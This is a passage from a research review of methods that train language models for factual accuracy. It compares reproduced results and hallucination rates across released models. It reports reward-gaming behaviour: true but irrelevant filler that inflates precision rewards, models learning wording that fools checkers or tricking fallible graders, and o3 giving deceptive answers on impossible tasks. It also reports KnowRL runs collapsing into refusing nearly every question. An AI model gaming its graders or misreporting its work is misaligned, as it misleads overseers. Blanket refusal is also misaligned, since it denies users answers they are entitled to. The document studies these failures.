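| KnowRL's released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | Continuous | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | Continuous | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
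| FAITH without the Wikipedia step, precision on "known" questions | Continuous | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

The FLAME experiment also repeated the earlier test of a general judge. One round of ordinary DPO lowered biography precision from 53.9% to 51.6%, nearly the same drop that Lin and colleagues had reported. But precision also fell slightly on factual requests (44.3% to 43.7%), where Lin and colleagues had found a gain, and by 3.2 points on FAVA. These results weaken the case that a general judge does little harm outside biographies, although they come from a single run with a different retrieval program. FLAME's lower win rate is harder to interpret, because Amatya and colleagues had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired version of the GPT-4 judge.

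The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run can't show what happens when training raises the reward substantially. The imitation stage is a better test. In the original study, imitation alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 released examples, but precision in their common tests rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The shortened reinforcement learning can't explain this discrepancy, which may come from differences in the test set, the checker or the training set-up.

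FAITH's estimator labelled 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the test set, as unknown to the model, but the model refused almost none of them, as expected from its reward. Most of the published improvement seems to come from the Wikipedia step, since the full system gained about ten points.

### FactAlign's three rounds

FactAlign is the only one of the five with more than one round of preference training. Amatya and colleagues scored the released Llama 3 8B model and its starting model on 190 prompts, and the released model's F1@100 was 2.68 points higher (confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15). Both models made about 46 claims per answer, but the released model made 12.0 unsupported claims, compared with 14.7 for the starting model. The gain is much smaller than the published 7.3 points, but it comes from better accuracy rather than longer answers.

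Amatya and colleagues got a different result when they retrained Gemma-2B for three rounds without the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in.

| F1@100, Gemma-2B | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, with general data | 61.7 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| Published, without general data | 61.7 | 61.3 | not run |
| Retrained, without general data | 42.8 | 36.6 | 40.1 |

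The starting scores differ because the retraining used a newer version of the test prompts, which lowers the same model's score by about 19 points. Amatya and colleagues compare their final loss of 2.6 points with the published loss of 0.4 points for training without general data. However, Huang and Chen ran that training for only one round, so the comparable figure is the 6.2-point loss after the first round of retraining. The next two rounds recovered a little over half of that loss, but the model still finished 2.6 points below its starting score.

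Huang and Chen attribute their own poor result without general data to overfitting and repetitive answers. Repetition doesn't explain the retraining result, because the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Answers also became shorter, from 705 words to 593, but contained more claims per 100 words (10.0, up from 7.7), and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

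Adding the general preferences changed Huang and Chen's one-round results by almost 16 points, so the preferences evidently contributed something the factual checker lacked. This might be stability, or a push towards longer answers, which F1@100 rewards.

### When refusing pays too well

KnowRL's outcome depended on the training settings. The released code uses a learning rate ten times the one reported in the paper. The table shows the percentage of questions the model refused in each fifth of training.

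| Run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's settings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No cold start, paper's settings | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| Cold start, released settings | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| No cold start, released settings | 65.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Amatya and colleagues also found a formatting error in the released code that caused the reasoning check to receive fewer than half the facts it should have. Fixing the error did not prevent the collapse into refusals.

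The first run did not collapse, which matches the published report, but its average reward settled at about −0.64. Refusing every question would have earned at least 0, even with the format wrong every time, so the model had not learned the best strategy available. More or faster training might have led it there.

The released KnowRL model refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for its starting model. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the starting model got 9 right out of 449 attempts and the trained model 2 out of 35, so one fewer correct answer would have halved the new score. The real benefit was that wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which the published accuracy figure doesn't show.

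*KARL* (2026) reports the same danger in other training that rewards abstention. With a batch size of 64, a model quickly learned to decline every question. KARL's own method, which is meant to track the model's knowledge, reduced Llama 3.1's hallucination rate on Natural Questions by 38.6% and also improved accuracy, so the collapse is avoidable.

### One model and one set of tests

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained each method through an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and kept Llama's own parameters fixed. These are the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions:

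| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% |

FLAME has the highest accuracy on attempted questions because it declined more often, not because it could answer more questions correctly. The difference from the untrained model has a standard error of about 4 points, so even this gain may be due to chance. FactGRPO has the highest overall accuracy and ranks first by F-score (6.6, against 5.7 for the untrained model), but it gave three and a half times as many wrong answers, which makes it a poor choice for most users.

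On TruthfulQA, which these tests graded as written answers, the untrained model was correct 41.6% of the time. FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two points of that, while FactGRPO fell to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%. FactGRPO declined 36.8% of questions, compared with 10.8% for the untrained model, although it had become much less cautious on SimpleQA. Even on the questions it attempted, its accuracy was lower than the untrained model's, at 36.6% compared with 46.6%.

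The preference or reinforcement-learning stage caused little of this. After imitation alone, FactGRPO already answered 5.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly and declined 41.6%. In the four methods with a separate imitation stage, the later stage changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points on either test.

The long-answer tests included 490 biographies. The last two columns count only claims that a judging model considered relevant to the prompt.

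| | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

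Only two improvements are statistically significant, and neither is convincing. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points in relevance-filtered F1@20, but the gain is not significant when the target number of claims is 23 instead of 20. FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average three words. They averaged 274 words before the model was trained to imitate short reference answers, and reinforcement learning did not restore the length. KnowRL's precision fell significantly.

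### True statements about something else

FactGRPO's reward gives the same credit to any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. Given a prompt for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of the model responded that it might have no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and soil, and listed some famous designers. The precision part of its reward was 0.93. If the response had ended after that disclaimer, the checker would have found no claims and the precision part would have been zero.

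The relevance bonus, at most 0.1, is too small to outweigh this. At the untrained model's usual precision, an honest attempt at a biography would earn about 0.45 even with the bonus. The bonus improved helpfulness in the original study, but Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their shorter run.

They found such filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across all methods that wrote at length, so this isn't good evidence that the reward caused it. The result does show that the reward fails to discourage filler, and a model trained for longer might exploit this more.

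Repetition can also inflate factuality scores. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could reach perfect precision by stating ten times that Biden is a human. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and not duplicates. Amatya and colleagues found a mild case in a FactAlign biography, where the checker gave credit twice for the statement that the subject was a community leader.

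*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that a stricter reward, given only if every claim in an answer had support, made answers much shorter early in a continuous run. Its solution is to list in advance what a good answer to each prompt should contain.

### How far the negative result goes

Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with small adapters and smaller budgets than the original studies used. Full-size training could well produce gains that theirs did not.

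The common test also put some methods at a disadvantage. FLAME relies on a model learning from its own answers, but here its imitation data came partly from people and partly from a different model, Llama 2 70B. Before training, Llama already declined 81% of SimpleQA questions, which left little to gain for a method that teaches abstention, such as KnowRL, whose original starting model declined only 10%.

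Amatya and colleagues contacted all five original teams about discrepancies between their papers and code. When Amatya and colleagues wrote their paper, only the FAITH team had replied. That team supplied the missing data for the Wikipedia step and confirmed that the settings for Llama 3 were lost.

These limits matter most for FactGRPO, which had a large published gain but a tiny reproduced one. The experiments show that another team working from the released materials on a modest budget should not expect to match the published gain, though they don't show that it was false.

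### Changing the scorer

Amatya and colleagues also scored the same answers in different ways.

Dropping irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests. FactGRPO had the highest precision on the general requests before filtering (62.4%), but afterwards it tied with KnowRL for the lowest among the methods that wrote full answers (47.1%).

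Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. With Wikipedia as the source, FLAME and FactGRPO scored above the untrained model instead of slightly below it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. FactAlign's lead over the untrained model shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3, but the large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

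Factuality scores vary with how they are computed. When the claim-extraction program ran twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Changing the target $K$ moved F1@K by more than 10 points. FAITH's precision on general requests was 10.1% if an answer with no claims scored zero, and 78.1% if such answers were left out.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found similar disagreement among five factuality metrics on 11 datasets. The metrics often misestimated a system's overall accuracy. They were also biased against answers that paraphrased their source heavily or drew on distant parts of it.

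Amatya and colleagues tested their checker by having two team members label 300 claims without seeing its results. The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims. Among those, 97% of the claims the checker accepted were supported, but only 65% of the claims it rejected were unsupported. The relevance filter was similarly right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops from filtering are upper limits.

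### What a gain of a few points is worth

Changing the scorer doesn't affect the trend if it shifts every round's score by the same amount. For example, if checking against Wikipedia lowers precision by 20 points both before and after training, the gain is unchanged. FactAlign's released model showed similar gains with two search methods, 2.68 points with web search and 3.13 with a search of all of Wikipedia. The measured trend can be wrong, however, when training changes how often the checker makes mistakes.

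Let $p$ be the share of claims that the evidence really supports, $a$ the chance that the checker accepts a supported claim, and $b$ the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. Measured precision is then

$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

The checker accepted about 43% of claims in the untrained model's biographies. Applying the audit's error rates gives $p \approx 62\%$, $a \approx 68\%$ and $b \approx 3\%$. These figures are rough because they rest on about 200 claims from a sample that was balanced rather than random.

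With $a$ and $b$ constant, a true gain of 3 points would appear as a gain of about 2, so the checker would understate progress. But if a round of training changes only the wording, so that the checker recognises 73% of supported claims instead of 68%, measured precision rises by 3 points although the answers are no more accurate. The bias against paraphrase that Godbole and Jia found makes this plausible, and a model trained repeatedly against one checker has many opportunities to learn the wording that the checker accepts.

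Factuality scores also vary by chance. When Amatya and colleagues scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +5.0. On a test of that size, a 3-point difference between training rounds could easily be noise.

By this standard, the 15-point rise in F1@100 that Huang and Chen reported after one round is far too large to be a scoring accident, although it came mostly from longer answers. Their 2-point rise in precision over three rounds could be one. The 3.6-point fall in precision after the second round of confidence training on Phi-3 Mini is borderline.

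Scoring every round's answers together on the same prompts removes some of the noise. Amatya and colleagues did this for FactAlign's released model, which let them establish a gain of only 2.68 points. It doesn't remove the variation between training runs, because that would require training each method several times.

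## Hallucination rates in successive released models

Commercial models go through far more feedback training than the models in academic experiments, so their error rates might show the effects of prolonged training. Developers publish these rates for each release, rather than each training round, in system cards, which are reports on a model's behaviour that accompany its release. Outside testers also publish scores for released models. Many things besides the number of training rounds change between releases.

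### From o1 to o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares these two reasoning models with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people. It reports an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each model without saying what the rate is a share of. For SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues add OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rate to the abstention rate and reach 100%, so both must be shares of all questions. The table is based on the assumption that the PersonQA figures are also shares of all questions, and its last three rows are calculated from the first two.

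| PersonQA, per 100 questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong (OpenAI's hallucination rate) | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Neither | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims, both correct and false, and that o4-mini does worse because smaller models know less. The figures fit this explanation. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If nothing else changed, it was right on about 41% of the extra attempts. A reward that gives nothing for an abstention would encourage such guessing, but OpenAI did not publish the reward and wrote that the cause needed more research. The rise on SimpleQA was smaller, from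 44% to 51%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test.

The bottom row of the table uses the formula of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. o3's hallucination rate is 33% by OpenAI's measure and 80% by this formula. The two measures also rank o3 and o4-mini differently. The gap between the measures widens as models answer more questions correctly. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a hallucination rate of 8% by OpenAI's measure, which counts all 100 questions, and 80% by Artificial Analysis's, which counts only the 10 it didn't get right.

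### The reversal in GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI dropped PersonQA and added tests of long answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mainly compares o3 with its successor, gpt-5-thinking. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, is a useful third point of comparison.

| | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no web search: false claims | 5.6% | 24.2% | 3.7% |
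| LongFact questions about people, places and things, no web search: false claims | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT conversations, with web search: false claims | 12.9% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA, no web search: wrong answers | 52% | 46% | 40% |

On the two long-answer tests without search, errors rose steeply with o3 and then fell back to about GPT-4o's level. On SimpleQA, errors fell with each successive model. More feedback training evidently doesn't have to make a model less accurate, but the results show no single trend.

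In ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 mainly by making fewer false claims rather than by saying less. OpenAI counted an average of 7.2 correct claims per answer from gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 from o3. Combined with the error rates, these averages imply that false claims fell from about 1.1 per answer to 0.3. A language model with web access judged whether claims were correct, and it agreed with people on 75% of claims. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that this judge tended to find more of the errors than people did.

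The smaller reasoning model improved in a different way, by declining to answer far more often. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers but no more correct ones.

OpenAI says reducing hallucinations was one focus of GPT-5's training. It trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on their own knowledge. It doesn't describe the reward for factual accuracy or the number of training rounds. It acknowledges that during reinforcement learning, models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because doing so can earn a high reward.

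Small changes between system cards are hard to interpret. OpenAI reported a SimpleQA error rate for o3 of 51% in April 2025 and 46% in August, and noted that it may have tested a later version of the model. That difference is almost as large as the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

### The 2026 releases

Later cards are even harder to combine into a series. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 listed false-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of answers with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. Both rates rose with GPT-5.1 and fell with GPT-5.2. But the original GPT-5 card had given 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers for what appears to be the same GPT-5 Thinking model. The claim rate in the later card is about a quarter of the original and the answer rate is about 50% higher,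 so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model itself.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which records these announcements, cautions that the figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation set and that such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

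OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. The difference was largest when the models did little reasoning. This is a reasonable test of whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but it may favor the new model because the conversations were selected for earlier models' mistakes and not for Astra's. The card's sections on training and hallucination describe no method for reducing factual errors.

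OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The 4.2% figure is the most widely quoted number for Astra, but it probably doesn't measure factual recall. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, and the announcement also says that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures.

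Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the two rates to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publication and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

Anthropic also lists reducing hallucinations among its core training objectives, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The summary reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. The stated objective does not show what the judge rewarded during training, or for how long.

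### Independent test of recall: AA-Omniscience

Independent tests at least apply one procedure to every developer's models. Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure the knowledge stored in a model. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. It has two main measures:

$$\text{net score} = 100\times\frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}.$$

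The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly. A model can therefore have a low rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. This model has only about a billion parameters and presumably declines to answer almost every question.

Hallucination rates again rose and then fell across OpenAI's recent models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with accuracy 4 points higher for Astra than for Sol. If Sol was as accurate as GPT-5.5, it answered about 40 of every 100 questions wrongly,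 and Astra about 20. Abstention alone can't explain this drop, because Astra also got more questions right.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average, so developers have apparently gained little by training on the public ones.

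The best models have clearly improved. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, the highest net score was 4.8, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By September 2026 the highest score on the original version was 44.

### Independent test of cited claims: HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations. A model answers an opening question and two follow-ups on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and must cite sources for its factual claims. A program then samples five claims from each answer and checks them against the cited sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or doesn't support it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinated, except in programming, where it is the share of answers that contain an invented package or function.

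| Hallucination rate | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, average | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, average | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% |

These models were among the strongest at the time, but their developers have since replaced them. Search roughly halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and reduced it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. It helped most with finding real references. On research papers, incorrect references from GPT-5.2 fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but the cited source still did not support 51.6% of claims. In two cases in the table, the rate was slightly higher with search.

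Without search, gpt-5-thinking has a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, compared with 3.7% on the biographies in OpenAI's system card. HalluHard has harder questions and a different definition of hallucination, which includes true statements with unsuitable citations. Its judging program agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supports a claim, and the two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

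### Refusal after reinforcement learning

Controlled experiments can suggest why o3 and its successor went in opposite directions. Linxin Song and colleagues (2025) studied what they call the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement fine-tuning. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, they warn that this training can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. This effect would explain much of the change from o1 to o3, which attempted most of the questions that o1 had left unanswered. However, it concerns questions with no answer, while PersonQA's questions have answers that the model may not know.

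OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, such as questions about a missing image or searches with a broken tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On a test with the images removed, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%, respectively.

But on AbstentionBench, a public test of unanswerable and badly posed questions, OpenAI found that the model's rate of correct abstention rose only from 44% to 53%. The large gains came in situations that closely resembled the training tasks, so a reward for admitting failure may not carry over well to other kinds of question. The *KnowRL* experiments showed the opposite danger, that a model rewarded for refusing may refuse nearly everything.

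Reasoning has no consistent effect on how often models decline to answer. Fan and colleagues found that, on short questions about obscure facts, GPT-5.2 declined more often when it reasoned first, whereas DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often.

### Separating repetition from everything else

A new release may have more parameters, newer training data, better search tools and a different policy on abstention, as well as more preference training. HalluHard shows how much some of these differences can affect hallucination rates. Without search or extended reasoning, the average rate fell by 13 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and it also differed by 13 points between the smallest and standard versions of GPT-5. Search lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 30 points. On legal questions, turning reasoning on at its highest setting lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 25.7%.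 Changes of this size could easily hide an effect of repeated preference training, or make one appear where there is none.

Developers could settle the matter by publishing error rates at regular checkpoints within one training run, which are saved copies of the model as training proceeds. For each checkpoint they would need to give:

- the shares of right, wrong and declined answers to a fixed set of short questions, with search off and the same amount of reasoning;
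- the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in long answers to a fixed set of prompts;
- what the judge rewarded, including how it scored an abstention;
- the variation when they repeat the test on the same checkpoint.

This would show whether errors rise or fall as training continues, but not whether the judge is the cause. To test that, a developer could start two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and amount of training, and remove the check on facts from one of them. A third run with the reference model held fixed would test whether gradual drift matters.

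There are partial precedents. The developers of Tülu 3 released a model from each stage of training, which made the comparison in *The Alignment Paradox* possible. In an addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared the model's August and October 2025 versions on SimpleQA, although two versions are too few to show a trend. The additional testing might not cost a large developer much. When Forlini asked about Astra's changing scores, an OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending partly on the exact checkpoint, so the company has presumably already tested more than one checkpoint.
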